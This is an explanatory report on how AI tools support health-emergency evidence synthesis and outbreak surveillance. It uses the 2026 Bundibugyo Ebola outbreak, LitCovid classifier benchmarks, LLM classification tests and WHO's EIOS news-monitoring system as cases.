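# AI for public health communication in emergencies: rapid evidence synthesis and its risks

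## How evidence becomes public advice during a health emergency

In an outbreak, health agencies have to tell people what to do while researchers are still finding out how the disease spreads and what treats it. Staff at health ministries, national institutes and the World Health Organization (WHO) read new studies and case reports, decide which to trust, and turn the findings into instructions that families and nurses can follow. Most of this work is reading and writing, and AI systems now do some of it. The most versatile are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can classify, summarise and write text. Errors are hard to avoid because the evidence keeps changing, so a summary that is accurate when it is written can be wrong a month later.

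The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in spring 2026 is a good example. Several related viruses cause Ebola disease, which is severe and often fatal. The cause this time is Bundibugyo virus, which had caused only two earlier outbreaks, in 2007 and 2012. WHO (2026) reported in late May that no licensed vaccine or specific treatment existed for it. Regulators had licensed a vaccine called Ervebo against a different species, formerly called Zaire ebolavirus, which left open whether it would also protect people from Bundibugyo virus.

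### Six steps from study to message

The first step is to collect the evidence. Librarians and reviewers search journal databases and preprint servers, and agencies ask laboratories for unpublished results. When a WHO advisory group considered Ervebo on 31 July, its members had published papers, preprints and unpublished data, including experiments that exposed monkeys and ferrets to the virus (WHO, 2026). For case data, Global.health (2026), which tracks outbreaks, built a list of individual confirmed cases from official and unofficial sources. AI can help with event-based surveillance, which looks for outbreaks in news, social media and other informal reports as well as official case counts.

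Curators next label each paper by topic so that the right specialists see it. This is called multi-label classification because a paper can have more than one topic. For example, a ferret study of Ervebo belongs under vaccines, animal experiments and immunology. Older software learns the topics from papers that people have already labelled, while an LLM can work from a written list of topics.

During screening, reviewers remove papers that aren't relevant to the question. Usually two people separately check each title and abstract against written criteria, then read the full text of the papers that remain. AI tools can list the papers most likely to be relevant first, or mark each one for inclusion or exclusion.

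The next step is data extraction, in which reviewers copy the important details of each study into a table, such as the number of animals, the dose and how many survived. LLMs can fill in these tables too, but accurate copying is not always enough, because sources can contain errors. In its late-May bulletin, for example, WHO dated the laboratory confirmation of this outbreak to 14 May 2025, a year too early. It also gave the delay since the first patient's symptoms on 25 April as four weeks, when by its own dates it was under three. A careful human reader would notice these errors, but an LLM may copy them into the table.

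Someone then has to summarise the evidence. The July group recommended Ervebo for a Phase 3 trial, a large test of whether a vaccine works in people. A second committee of immunisation experts met in August, and WHO (2026) concluded in guidance dated 31 August that some findings suggested cross-protection, but that the evidence could not show whether the vaccine gives people meaningful protection. LLMs can draft summaries like this in seconds, but the typical danger is overgeneralisation, which means stating a finding more broadly or firmly than the study supports. A Nigerian newspaper story carried by allAfrica, *WHO Recommends a Clinical Trial of Ebola Vaccine Against Bundibugyo Virus* (2026), kept the hedges, reporting that preliminary animal data suggested the vaccine "may provide some cross-protection". Without "animal" and "may", the sentence would start to sound like advice to get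 vaccinated.

The last step is the public message, which communications staff, health ministries, radio presenters and community health workers deliver. *WHO Announces New Ebola Vaccine Guidelines for the DRC* (Global Issues, 2026) reported that WHO wanted communities to hear that vaccination with Ervebo does not replace proven control measures. This was a sensible precaution because the news was easy to misread. In August the DRC received an allocation of 70,000 Ervebo doses, of which only 20,000 were for the trial and the rest were for health and frontline workers under WHO's existing recommendations. EMPHNET's *WHO and Africa CDC welcome the allocation of Ebola vaccines* stated plainly that nobody knew whether the vaccine protects humans against Bundibugyo. AI can draft and translate public messages, and chatbots can answer questions. People can also skip the agencies and ask a commercial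 chatbot, which goes from evidence to advice in a few seconds without a health official checking the answer.

### Why agencies do not wait for better evidence

The most trusted way to answer a medical question is a systematic review, in which researchers search for every relevant study, screen and grade the studies by a method fixed in advance, and combine the results. This often takes a year or more. A year-long review that began when the DRC declared the outbreak on 15 May 2026 would finish in May 2027, after the vaccine trial's results are expected.

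So agencies take shortcuts. A rapid review saves time by shortening or dropping some steps of a full systematic review. For example, one person may screen studies instead of two, or the search may cover fewer databases. A living review is updated as new studies appear. Rapid reviews can miss studies, and living reviews need people to keep working on them long after the first version is published.

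Before publishing a paper, a journal normally sends it to other scientists in the field, who look for errors and may ask for changes. This process, called peer review, can take months. A preprint is a research paper made public before peer review. Preprints get findings out quickly, but readers have to check the work themselves, and the final version may differ. Peer review can also miss serious errors or invented data. When these are found in a published paper, the journal can issue a retraction, a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper, as journals did with some COVID-19 studies. The notice goes on the journal's own page, but it does not reach the reviews, news stories and AI training data that already contain the finding.

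### Measuring what a system finds and misses

Suppose that 1,000 new papers arrive and 50 of them matter. A screening system flags 80 papers, of which 40 are among the 50.

- Recall is the share of truly relevant items that the system finds: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly relevant: 40 of 80, or 50%.
- The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62.

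Plain accuracy would be misleading here. This system gets 950 of the 1,000 papers right, counting those it correctly ignored, but so would a system that flagged nothing. F1 avoids that problem, though it treats recall and precision as equally important, and in screening they rarely are. A wrongly flagged paper takes up only a minute or two of a reviewer's time, while a missed one may be the only study showing that a treatment does harm.

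### What a language model knows, and until when

An LLM learns by predicting the next words in a vast body of text, and is then trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. Its training data contains nothing published after a certain date, called the training cut-off. A model with a cut-off in March 2026 has learned nothing about the current epidemic, though it may have learned about the 2012 outbreak of Bundibugyo, which had 59 cases. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a set of documents, or the web, for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then answers from those passages. This works only if the search finds the current document and the model follows it over an older one.

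### How fast the evidence moved in the Ebola epidemic

On 5 May, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the DRC's Ituri province, where four health workers had died within four days (WHO's first situation report, *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak*, 2026). A laboratory in Kinshasa identified the illness as Bundibugyo virus disease on 15 May. Two days later, WHO's Director-General declared an international emergency.

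The figures below are all for the DRC. They come from a speech the head of WHO gave to ministers on 25 May (WHO, 2026) and from the August (WHO, 2026) and December (WHO, 2026) issues of WHO's outbreak bulletin, both titled *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*.

| | 25 May | 26 August | 2 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases | 101 | 5,794 | 12,550 |
| Deaths among confirmed cases | 10 | 2,786 | 6,209 |
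| Deaths as a share of confirmed cases | 10% | 48.1% | 49.5% |
| Suspected cases | more than 900 | no longer in WHO's weekly report | – |

The row for suspected cases counts anyone whom surveillance picks up or who arrives at a health centre with symptoms, whereas a confirmed case is a person who has tested positive. Early Ebola looks much like malaria, so many suspected cases turn out to be something else. WHO reported 906 suspected cases in the DRC on 29 May, and by 2 June the figure was 116. A WHO spokesman said the others had different diseases or "just had fever and nothing else" (Reuters, *WHO says suspected Ebola cases drop to 116 after hundreds ruled out*, 2026). Some had instead been confirmed. WHO's head described staff working through a backlog and either confirming cases or ruling them out (Fletcher, *Sharp Decline in Number of Suspected Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Cases*, 2026). Adding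 suspected and confirmed cases together would have made the epidemic appear to shrink from about 1,000 cases to 437 in eight days, even though confirmed cases tripled to 321 over the same period.

The early death rate can be even more misleading. In late May, 10 of the 101 confirmed patients had died, so a summary could have stated, with correct arithmetic, that the disease kills one patient in ten. By August the share was nearly half, though the virus had probably not changed much. In May, many of the confirmed patients were still ill, and another 220 deaths were classed as suspected. The two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks had killed roughly 30% to 50% of patients, so the May figure should have looked oddly low to anyone who knew the history.

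A summary of outbreak evidence can be out of date within a month. One based on the 3 November count in WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) would have given 10,668 confirmed cases and 5,198 deaths. By 2 December, those figures were too low by 1,882 cases, about 15% of the new total, and 1,011 deaths. The summary would also have listed 51 health zones with active transmission, when the number had fallen to 44. It would have missed the 4 November news, in allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* (2026), that experts wanted to add two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo to a trial that until then was testing only Ervebo. It would also have directed readers to recommendations that WHO replaced on 25 November. Its information on Ervebo would have stayed accurate for longer, since WHO expected no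 vaccine results before early 2027.

A month's delay in updating a summary mattered far more in spring. WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) reports that confirmed cases had passed 1,000 by 21 June, so a summary from 25 May would have missed about nine in ten of them.

Even up-to-date sources disagree slightly. On 3 December, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, announced 12,515 cases and 6,166 deaths (Xinhua, *Ebola outbreak tops 12,500 cases as response sees mixed progress*, 2026), both a little below WHO's figures for the day before.

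### New counts, revised findings and replaced advice

These examples mix three kinds of change, and each calls for a different repair.

New counts are the simplest updates to handle. The November total was correct for 3 November and misleads only readers who take it as current. Putting the date beside the number mostly solves this, but trends need more care. In late August the three-week case total fell by 3.1%, and WHO's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) warned that reporting delays might explain the drop. An automated summary could easily have reported that "cases are falling", but by December the total had more than doubled.

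A revised finding shows that an earlier statement about the same facts was mistaken or no longer holds. Examples include the hundreds of suspected cases that turned out not to be Ebola and a small correction in June, when WHO (2026) cut the number of infected health workers in Uganda from five to four after reclassifying a case. A retraction is the most extreme kind of revision. Dating the old statement does not help much, because its readers have no reason to think anything is wrong with it, so somebody has to correct every copy.

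Replaced advice may have been reasonable when WHO issued it, but it is no longer in force. WHO has issued three sets of emergency recommendations in this epidemic, in May, August and November. It has also published two guidance documents on Ervebo under almost identical titles, and a search system could retrieve either. In the first, dated 28 May, WHO (2026) called the evidence very limited and advised against using the vaccine outside controlled research. In August, WHO kept the restriction but called for a trial in which researchers vaccinate the contacts of confirmed patients. It also allowed for exceptional use where research was not feasible and reliable records could track the people vaccinated, as Peoples Gazette reported in *WHO restricts Ervebo vaccine use in Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). A chatbot that answered from the May document would get the main restriction right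 but miss the August changes, which makes the error hard to spot.

### What different studies of AI can show

Researchers test AI on this work in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable. One way is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, such as sorting papers that experts have already labelled by topic. Benchmarks are the fairest way to compare systems, but a high score does not show that a system saves time or prevents mistakes in an agency. In a fast-moving outbreak, the known answers also go out of date.

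Field records show which alerts a system raised in real use, and when. They are the only direct evidence from actual outbreaks. But they usually lack a comparison, so it is hard to know whether people would have noticed an outbreak just as soon without the system. Often, the organisation that runs the system also keeps the records.

That comparison requires a trial in which people do the same job with and without AI, ideally with random assignment. Trials can measure time saved and errors made, but they are slow and often small, and the AI may be several versions old by the time the results come out.

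In an experiment, researchers change one thing and measure the effect. They might show readers the same message with different labels for who wrote it, or add a retracted paper to a model's sources. Experiments provide good evidence about causes but weaker evidence about what people do in an epidemic, since someone who rates a message as convincing in an online survey may still not go to the clinic.

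In an audit, researchers put questions to a chatbot or search engine that the public uses, and experts grade the answers. This can show what a person asking those questions on those days would have read, but not how many people ask them or what they do with the answers. The company may also change the product the following week.

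## Benchmark tests of sorting research papers by topic

Topic sorting is well suited to benchmarking because once people have labeled a set of papers, researchers can score any number of systems against those labels. The largest tests date from the COVID-19 pandemic, before most agencies had access to LLMs. The best systems reached F1 scores above 0.9, but scores dropped on newer papers and much further on papers about other coronaviruses.

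### From text to labels

A topic classifier usually starts from a paper's title and abstract. The software converts the words into numbers and uses them to calculate a score between 0 and 1 for each topic. Any topic that scores above a threshold, often 0.5, becomes a label. Suppose a study of Ervebo in ferrets scores 0.91 for treatment, 0.64 for disease mechanism and 0.08 for transmission. With a threshold of 0.5, the paper is labeled treatment and mechanism, but with a threshold of 0.7 it is labeled only treatment. A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, so it suits an agency that worries most about missing papers.

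To train the software, people label thousands of papers by hand, and the software adjusts its calculations until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Most of the classifiers in this section build on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that is tiny by current standards. BERT has already had general training on a large body of text, so it needs fewer labelled papers than software trained from scratch. BioBERT is a version with extra training on biomedical research.

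### LitCovid and the labelling bottleneck

Most of the test papers come from LitCovid, a collection of COVID-19 research that the US National Library of Medicine launched in February 2020. Every day, software identifies new COVID-19 papers in PubMed, the library's database of biomedical research. Chen, Allot and colleagues (2022) report in *LitCovid in 2022* that the collection grew from 55,000 papers in October 2020 to about 300,000 by September 2022. It grew steadily by about 10,000 papers a month, or about 9% of everything new in PubMed.

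LitCovid began with eight topics: Mechanism, Transmission, Diagnosis, Treatment, Prevention, Case Report, Epidemic Forecasting and General Information. A paper can have several topics, but Case Report and General Information are never combined with another topic. Some of the boundaries are surprising, such as the placement of vaccine development under Treatment.

At first, two part-time curators assigned topics by hand with little help from software. Chen, Allot and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-label classification for biomedical literature*, explain why this became the bottleneck. On a typical day 319 new papers arrived, and on the busiest day more than 2,500. At two minutes a paper, labelling the busiest day's papers would have taken 83 hours. Topics are also harder to recognise than the names of things such as drugs. The Treatment topic, for example, includes both a paper on managing diarrhoea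 in COVID-19 patients and one about a pocket on a viral protein that a future drug might fit. Early software reached an F1 score of 0.99 at picking out COVID-19 papers and 0.94 at finding names, but only 0.80 at assigning topics.

LitCovid has outlived many similar projects. *Coronavirus Resources* (2020), a list kept by the EPPI-Centre, a London research group, still described LitCovid as updated daily in its final edition of January 2025, when many other collections on the list had stopped or disappeared. The National Library of Medicine's *LitCovid* (2021), a US government catalogue entry, also described daily updates when the library last changed it in June 2025. Together they are good evidence that LitCovid was maintained until mid-2025, but they don't show its state in December 2026. Growth had slowed by November 2024, when the total was more than 437,000 papers according to a study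 protocol, *Patient-Related Metadata Reported in Sequencing Studies of SARS-CoV-2*. That total implies roughly 5,000 new papers a month since September 2022.

### The BioCreative VII competition

In 2021 the LitCovid team asked outside researchers for better classifiers through BioCreative, a long-running series of competitions for software that analyses biomedical text. The organisers supplied 33,699 papers with labels that curators had checked, of which 24,960 were for training, 6,239 for tuning and 2,500 for the final test. They left out the General Information topic because they had given priority to labelling papers with abstracts. Nineteen teams made 80 submissions.

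The results depend on how F1 is averaged across topics. A macro average calculates F1 for each topic and then takes the plain mean, so a rare topic counts as much as a common one. A micro average adds up the correct, missed and wrong labels from all topics and calculates a single F1 from the totals, so common topics dominate. If a classifier does well on two common topics and fails on a rare one, for example, its micro average will be higher than its macro average.

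| Topic | Papers on the topic | Found | Missed | Wrongly labelled | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 500 | 475 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
| Prevention | 400 | 380 | 20 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Transmission | 20 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 0.17 |
| All labels together | 920 | 857 | 63 | 47 | 0.94 |

The micro F1 is high, at 0.94, but the macro F1 is (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.17) ÷ 3, or 0.69. An agency that looked only at the micro score would not know that the classifier had missed 18 of the 20 papers on how the disease spreads, which is one of the first things people need to know in an outbreak.

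The competition data had the same imbalance. Of the 2,500 test papers, 1,035 were on Treatment, 128 on Transmission and 41 on Epidemic Forecasting. A team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia had the best micro F1 (0.918) and the best macro F1 (0.888). ML-Net, an existing classifier that the organisers ran for comparison, had a micro F1 of 0.844 and a macro F1 of 0.766. A team from Dalian University of Technology had the best score (0.939) on a third measure, which calculates F1 for each paper and then averages the results. Overall, the teams did worst on Transmission, although they also improved most on ML-Net there.

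Of the 17 teams that described their methods, 14 used transformers, the type of neural network behind both BERT and today's LLMs. The Philadelphia team trained a separate classifier for each topic. The Dalian team added information about which topics tend to occur together, and a team from Taiwan combined the votes of several copies of BioBERT. The four best micro scores differed by less than half a point, so these choices made little difference among the top systems. A Spanish team used a much simpler method, applying logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, to weighted word counts, and reached 0.825 with very little computing.

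It isn't clear how much higher the scores could go, because the labels are partly a matter of judgement. When the two curators separately labelled the same 200 papers, their choices had an overall correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. For Transmission it was 0.66, though only four papers in the sample had that label. The curators then divided up the remaining papers and discussed the hard cases. In *Document Classification for COVID-19 Literature*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Zeng and colleagues (2020) examined 50 apparent mistakes by two classifiers trained on LitCovid. In 34% of them, the label was wrong and their best classifier was right. So some of the remaining errors are in the curators' labels, and a small gain in F1 above 0.9 may only reflect a closer match to their labelling habits.

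### Newer papers and other diseases

A good score on older papers is useful only if the classifier also performs well on new ones. The competition tested this to a limited extent, since its test papers entered LitCovid between 16 June and 22 August 2021, just after the organisers had released the training data. Chen, Du and colleagues (2022) went further in *LitMC-BERT*, which presents the classifier that LitCovid adopted after the competition. They tested it on the competition papers and on a random sample of 3,000 papers from the last three months of 2021.

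| Test papers | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | Papers with every label right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 from June to August 2021 | 0.913 | 0.878 | 80% |
| 3,000 from October to December 2021 | 0.863 | 0.841 | 65% |

The share of papers with at least one missing or wrong label rose from about a fifth to about a third. LitCovid's previous classifier got worse by a similar amount, so the problem was not limited to one design. The paper does not explain the decline. The passage of time may be the cause, but the autumn sample may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully curators had checked its labels. The new classifier's main advantage was speed. It took 0.56 seconds a paper on ordinary processors, compared with 2.97 for the old one. On the busiest day, the new classifier would have taken 23 minutes and the old one about two hours.

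The LitCovid team's later overview of the collection gives an F1 score of 0.92 for topic labelling. The score was almost certainly measured on papers from the summer of 2021 rather than 2022, because the numbers of training and test papers match the competition's exactly.

A new emergency usually involves a different disease, and classifiers trained on papers about one disease may be less accurate on papers about another. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues trained classifiers on LitCovid papers from 2020 and tested them on 100 papers from a broader collection that also covers related coronaviruses such as SARS and MERS. BioBERT's micro F1 dropped from 0.86 to 0.70, and the share of papers with every label right dropped from 75% to 36%. The researchers concluded that the classifiers had trouble separating the signs of each topic from general COVID-19 content.

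The test used only 100 papers, and 70 of them were labeled Mechanism, compared with about 15% of the LitCovid set. That difference alone could explain some of the drop. But SARS and COVID-19 are caused by closely related viruses, so a classifier trained on COVID-19 papers would probably do no better on Ebola papers than on SARS papers, since Ebola spreads differently and has its own vaccines and tests.

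The alternative is to label new papers and retrain the models. In the same study, the BERT-type models came close to their best scores with 20% of the training data, or about 3,200 papers. Researchers published that many on COVID-19 in ten days, but they might take years to publish as many on a rarer disease such as Bundibugyo. Someone would also have to label the papers during the outbreak.

### When words and questions change

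A classifier links words to topics according to the papers in its training set. If researchers start using different words, or use the old ones in other contexts, those links become less reliable.

In early 2020 nobody had a name for COVID-19 symptoms that lasted for months, so LitCovid had no topic for them. Patients came up with the name "long COVID", and the curators added a topic later. By 2022 it covered nearly 10,000 papers, and Chen and colleagues found that almost 70% of them did not use the name in the title or abstract. The team collected more than 800 other terms for the condition. A PubMed keyword filter found only 2,261 papers when LitCovid had 9,084 on the topic. The filter also picked up false matches, including a paper on "Short-Term and Long-Term COVID-19 Pandemic Forecasting".

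LitCovid's classifier for the new topic had a recall of 88% and a precision of 77%, for an F1 score of 0.82. Nearly a quarter of the papers it flagged were not about the topic, so people continued to check them. Adding a topic late also creates a backlog, because curators or software have to review every paper already in the collection.

Search terms also go out of date. In 2021, a team at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, set up a weekly PubMed search for long COVID. The team added LitCovid's long COVID filter as a second alert in July 2022. The team's review, *Long COVID in adults*, describes several revisions to the search terms by 2025 as the research changed.

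Familiar words can also lead software to misclassify papers. Once COVID-19 was widespread, researchers began to mention it in papers on other topics. One tuberculosis study mentioned it only in describing tuberculosis as the second deadliest infectious disease after COVID-19. LitCovid's curators found hundreds of papers like this and added them to the training data so the software would learn to exclude them.

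The questions staff need to answer can change during an emergency even if the terminology stays the same. In May 2026, one label for vaccine papers would have been enough for Bundibugyo, because Ervebo was the only licensed vaccine under discussion. By November, experts wanted to add two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo to the trial. Staff comparing the three would then have needed a separate label for each, which a classifier trained in May could not have assigned.

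### Broad topics and missing judgements

Gupta, Aeron and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in COVID-19 Publications*, called LitCovid's categories "overly broad". They used latent Dirichlet allocation, which groups words that tend to appear in the same papers and needs no human labels. It produced 25 topics from about 13,000 abstracts, including mental health, pregnancy and telemedicine. Prevention was the broadest LitCovid category by this measure, because its mix of topics was the closest to that of COVID-19 research as a whole. In the competition data, 44% of papers had this label, so filtering by it removes only a little over half of them.

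The criticism is fair for anyone with a specific question, such as whether masks work in schools. But the automatic method outputs lists of words, and people have to decide what each list means. Gupta and colleagues named one topic Oncology, although most of its top ten words concern intensive care and ventilators. Finer topics also leave fewer training papers for each, and the competition teams already had trouble with Transmission, which made up 5% of the test set. A sensible compromise would be to keep a few broad labels fixed and let staff add or drop narrow ones as questions change.

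The same study shows that the mix of research topics can shift quickly. Genome sequencing made up 41% of the mix in January 2020 and a much smaller share later, while mental health's share grew. A classifier trained on the first month's papers would have had plenty of examples about genome sequencing and hardly any about mental health.

Topic labels, broad or narrow, don't measure a study's quality. A large randomised trial, a computer model of how a drug might bind to a protein, and a paper with invented data can all get the Treatment label, and a paper keeps its label even if the journal retracts it. When software uses labels to choose what to summarise, a count of 500 papers on a treatment can look like strong support even if most of them don't report testing it in patients. The people who screen and grade studies have to judge quality separately.

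### Sorting with large language models

The results so far are dated in that an agency starting today would probably try an LLM first. Staff can write the topics and their definitions into the prompt (the text given to the model) and ask which ones apply to each paper, without having to label thousands of papers. To add a topic, they edit the prompt and run the papers through again.

The most relevant test comes from the UK Health Security Agency. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks*, Harris, Laurence and colleagues (2024) tested 11 open-weight LLMs on 16 tasks. An agency can download these models and run them on its own computers. The table gives the lowest and highest micro F1 scores on five of the tasks. Each item has one correct answer, so micro F1 is the share of items the model got right. The prompts contained instructions but no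 worked examples.

| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of eight topics for a page of agency guidance | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Decide whether a passage contains a recommendation | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Grade advice in a research paper as absent, weak or strong | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Grade how firmly a research paper claims cause and effect | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Classify a person's contact with an infected patient | 0.22 | 0.53 |

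The LLM score of 0.96 on guidance topics can't be compared directly with the 0.92 of the best LitCovid classifiers. In the guidance task, each page needed only one label, and the topics were as different as radiation and sexually transmitted infections. LitCovid papers are all about the same disease and often need several labels.

The contact task is more relevant to a new emergency. The researchers used GPT-4 to write invented answers in the style of questionnaires from the mpox outbreak, and each model had to sort them by rules given in the prompt. General knowledge was little help because the rules were specific to the task. Outbreak teams often work with similarly specific definitions, which they have written recently and may soon change. Even the best model sorted only about half of the answers correctly, although the main attraction of LLMs is that they can follow a new written definition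 immediately. Adding ten difficult examples with their correct classifications to the prompt raised most models' scores by more than 10 percentage points.

The cause-and-effect task is relevant to the quality problem because an LLM that could grade claims reliably would provide information that topic labels don't, but none of these models could. GPT-4 Turbo, one of three OpenAI models that Harris and colleagues ran on 11 of the tasks, scored highest, at 0.64. The task also measures only how firmly authors state a claim, and they can state one very firmly even in a bad study.

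Some errors were in formatting rather than understanding. One older model scored 0.44 on sorting news headlines, mostly because it didn't put its answers in the required format, while every other model scored at least 0.90. Software can often catch and fix such errors. The researchers deliberately used simple prompts and treated their scores as a lower bound on what each model could do.

All of these models are now at least two years old, so 0.53 is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. People already use newer models to sort papers. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a 2026 review, used GPT-5 mini to help sort 761 papers by medical specialty, allowing more than one specialty per paper. Published tests lag behind this use. *Evaluating large language models for domain-specific scholarly metadata classification*, a September 2026 study of papers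 on computer modelling and simulation, still described detailed sorting in technical fields as underexplored, particularly when models are given few or no examples.

An agency can build its own benchmark by having two people label a few hundred recent papers on the current outbreak and comparing their labels with the model's. They should add extra papers on rare topics. If 5% of papers are about transmission, a random sample of 300 will contain only about 15 of them, too few to tell a good classifier from a mediocre one on that topic.

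## Records from systems that watch the news for outbreaks

Research papers come out weeks or months after an outbreak begins. The first public sign is more likely to be a local news story about unexplained deaths or a worried post on social media. Event-based surveillance is designed to detect these signs early. One of the most widely used systems is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which WHO leads.

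Field records show that EIOS and similar tools have detected some outbreaks early. But most of these records come from organisations with a stake in the tools, and few include a comparison. The tools also faced a hard test in 2026, when Ebola spread in the DRC for about three months before anyone identified it.

### From news article to verified signal

WHO and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed EIOS together. According to WHO's *Collaboration*, a web page about the technology, the system takes in hundreds of thousands of articles a day from tens of thousands of public online sources. The volume rose tenfold early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

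Software checks each source for new articles and copies their text. WHO is extending this to images and PDF files, and also wants the software to pick out numbers such as counts of suspected or confirmed cases.

Many articles are near-copies, because dozens of outlets may run the same news agency story. These systems usually group articles with almost identical wording, so that an analyst has to read the story only once. But if a newspaper reprints yesterday's story with a new death toll, the system may group the two versions together, and the analyst may miss the new figure.

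EIOS then sorts articles into hundreds of categories, using keyword rules in many languages. A rule for Ebola-like diseases, for example, might look for "Ebola" or "Marburg", or for "fever", "bleeding" and "deaths" in the same article. This method is older than the trained classifiers that LitCovid uses. People can see why a rule picked an article and can add a new term without retraining a model, but a rule misses any wording that nobody thought to include.

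The software also tags each article with the places and organisations it mentions. Choosing the right location on the map can be difficult, because a story written in Kinshasa about deaths in Mongbwalu should appear in Mongbwalu.

From here on, people do most of the work. Analysts set up boards, which are saved searches for certain topics, places and dates. They skim the results, discard most of them and flag the few that could be signs of a threat. To verify a signal, they look for other reports and ask local health officials what is happening. An agency decides whether to act only after these checks.

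Some users have added AI to help them skim articles. EIOS (2025) reported in its September newsletter that WHO's Africa office had built a browser extension with a text classifier that highlights likely health alerts. The Robert Koch Institute is working with WHO on a similar filter, which learns from articles that analysts have marked as relevant or not and scores each new article for relevance.

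### Version 2.0 and who uses it

WHO moved users to EIOS version 2.0 at the end of September 2025 and officially launched it in Berlin on 13 October. According to the November newsletter (EIOS, 2025), the new version added AI, new data sources and an easier interface in several languages. Groups of users in different countries can also share boards. A single set of categories for all users was planned but not yet available.

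WHO planned for the first release to focus on the interface and on sharing between users, with advanced AI analysis to follow in later releases. The planned features include summaries of groups of articles, alerts about unusual patterns, and searches by meaning instead of keywords. Version 2.0 is therefore better seen as a base for these features than as proof that they work.

WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources* reports that 120 countries and 30 organisations and networks were using the system by the end of 2025. These figures count who has access, but don't measure how much they use the system or what they gain from it. Ghana's group has more than 50 members, from agencies for health, animals, the environment, disasters, and food and drugs. The group at the aid organisation Samaritan's Purse has four members.

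Paolo Tizzani of the World Organisation for Animal Health, which uses EIOS, told WHO that information found through the system now leads to roughly 10% to 15% of all official reports of exceptional animal health events. Some of those reports might still have arrived without EIOS, but later.

### The Korean evaluation

The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency began using EIOS routinely in 2023 and then evaluated it. From June to October that year, its staff screened nearly 100,000 media articles, or about 650 a day. They found 425 events, most often dengue fever and mpox. The September 2025 EIOS newsletter summarised the results and highlighted eight events that Korean staff had found an average of 20 days before official postings.

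Twenty days is a long time in an outbreak, since cases that double every ten days would quadruple in that time. But these eight events were less than 2% of the total, and EIOS gave no such lead for the other 417. With only eight events, one very early detection could also raise the average a lot. For example, the average would still be 20 days if seven events were found nine days early and one was found 97 days early.

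Official postings are a sensible comparison, since an agency without EIOS would probably rely on them. However, governments often know about an outbreak before they announce it, and they may warn other governments privately. The lead over any private warning to Korean officials may therefore have been shorter than 20 days.

Recall is also unknown, because nobody can tell from the 425 events how many others the staff missed. Researchers could estimate it by listing every outbreak that official sources eventually confirmed in those five months and checking how many had appeared in EIOS, and when.

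### Why rare signals bring so many false alarms

The Korean figures show why analysts still have so much to read. Suppose, for simplicity, that 100,000 articles include exactly one about each of the 425 events, so only 0.425% are relevant. Suppose also that a classifier finds 95% of the relevant articles and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

It would find 404 of the 425 relevant articles. It would also flag 5% of the 99,575 irrelevant ones, which is 4,979 false alarms. So a classifier that is right 95% of the time would be wrong about 12 of every 13 articles it flags. The general formula is:

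precision = (recall × share relevant) ÷ (recall × share relevant + false alarm rate × share irrelevant)

When relevant articles are very rare, precision depends mainly on the false alarm rate. In the table, recall stays at 95% and only the false alarm rate changes. The last column assumes that the classifier finds all eight early events.

| Irrelevant articles wrongly flagged | Relevant articles found | False alarms | Precision | Flagged articles for each early event |
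|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 404 | 4,979 | 7.5% | 673 |
| 1% | 404 | 996 | 29% | 175 |
| 0.1% | 404 | 100 | 80% | 63 |

Even the weakest of these classifiers would be useful. At a minute per article, reading all 100,000 would take about 1,670 hours, while reading only the 5,383 flagged ones would take about 90 hours but miss 21 events. False alarms waste much more time at the next stage, since checking a signal with a provincial health office can take hours. This is a good reason to have a person read flagged articles before anyone calls officials.

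The assumption of one article per event is too pessimistic for most events. If each event appeared in ten articles, 4,250 articles would be relevant, and the weakest classifier's precision would rise from 7.5% to 46%. The classifier would also have several chances to detect each event. But the assumption is about right for early signals, which are the most valuable, because perhaps only one local outlet has covered the story by then.

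A trained classifier may also perform worst on outbreaks of unfamiliar diseases, which matter most, because it would have plenty of past articles about dengue and mpox to learn from but few or none about an unfamiliar disease. LitCovid's classifiers similarly had few papers on Transmission.

### What else the articles contain

News reports can also help an agency after it knows about an outbreak. In *Contextual Insights for Infectious Pathogen Surveillance*, Kader, Medialdea Carrera and colleagues (2026) examined what EIOS articles could add to case counts in four past outbreaks: influenza A in Brazil in 2021, the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in Kenya in 2021, measles in Afghanistan in 2021 and 2022, and diphtheria in Nigeria in 2022 and 2023. For each outbreak, they used boards to filter articles by keyword, place and date, then read the articles and recorded the themes.

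In all four outbreaks, the articles contained information missing from case counts, such as hospital problems, difficulty getting vaccines, risks from large gatherings and what people thought of control measures. Shortages of hospital beds and vaccines came up most in the influenza and COVID-19 outbreaks. Articles mentioned vaccine hesitancy, misinformation, floods and earthquakes less often. They covered vaccination campaigns and other medical measures more than social measures.

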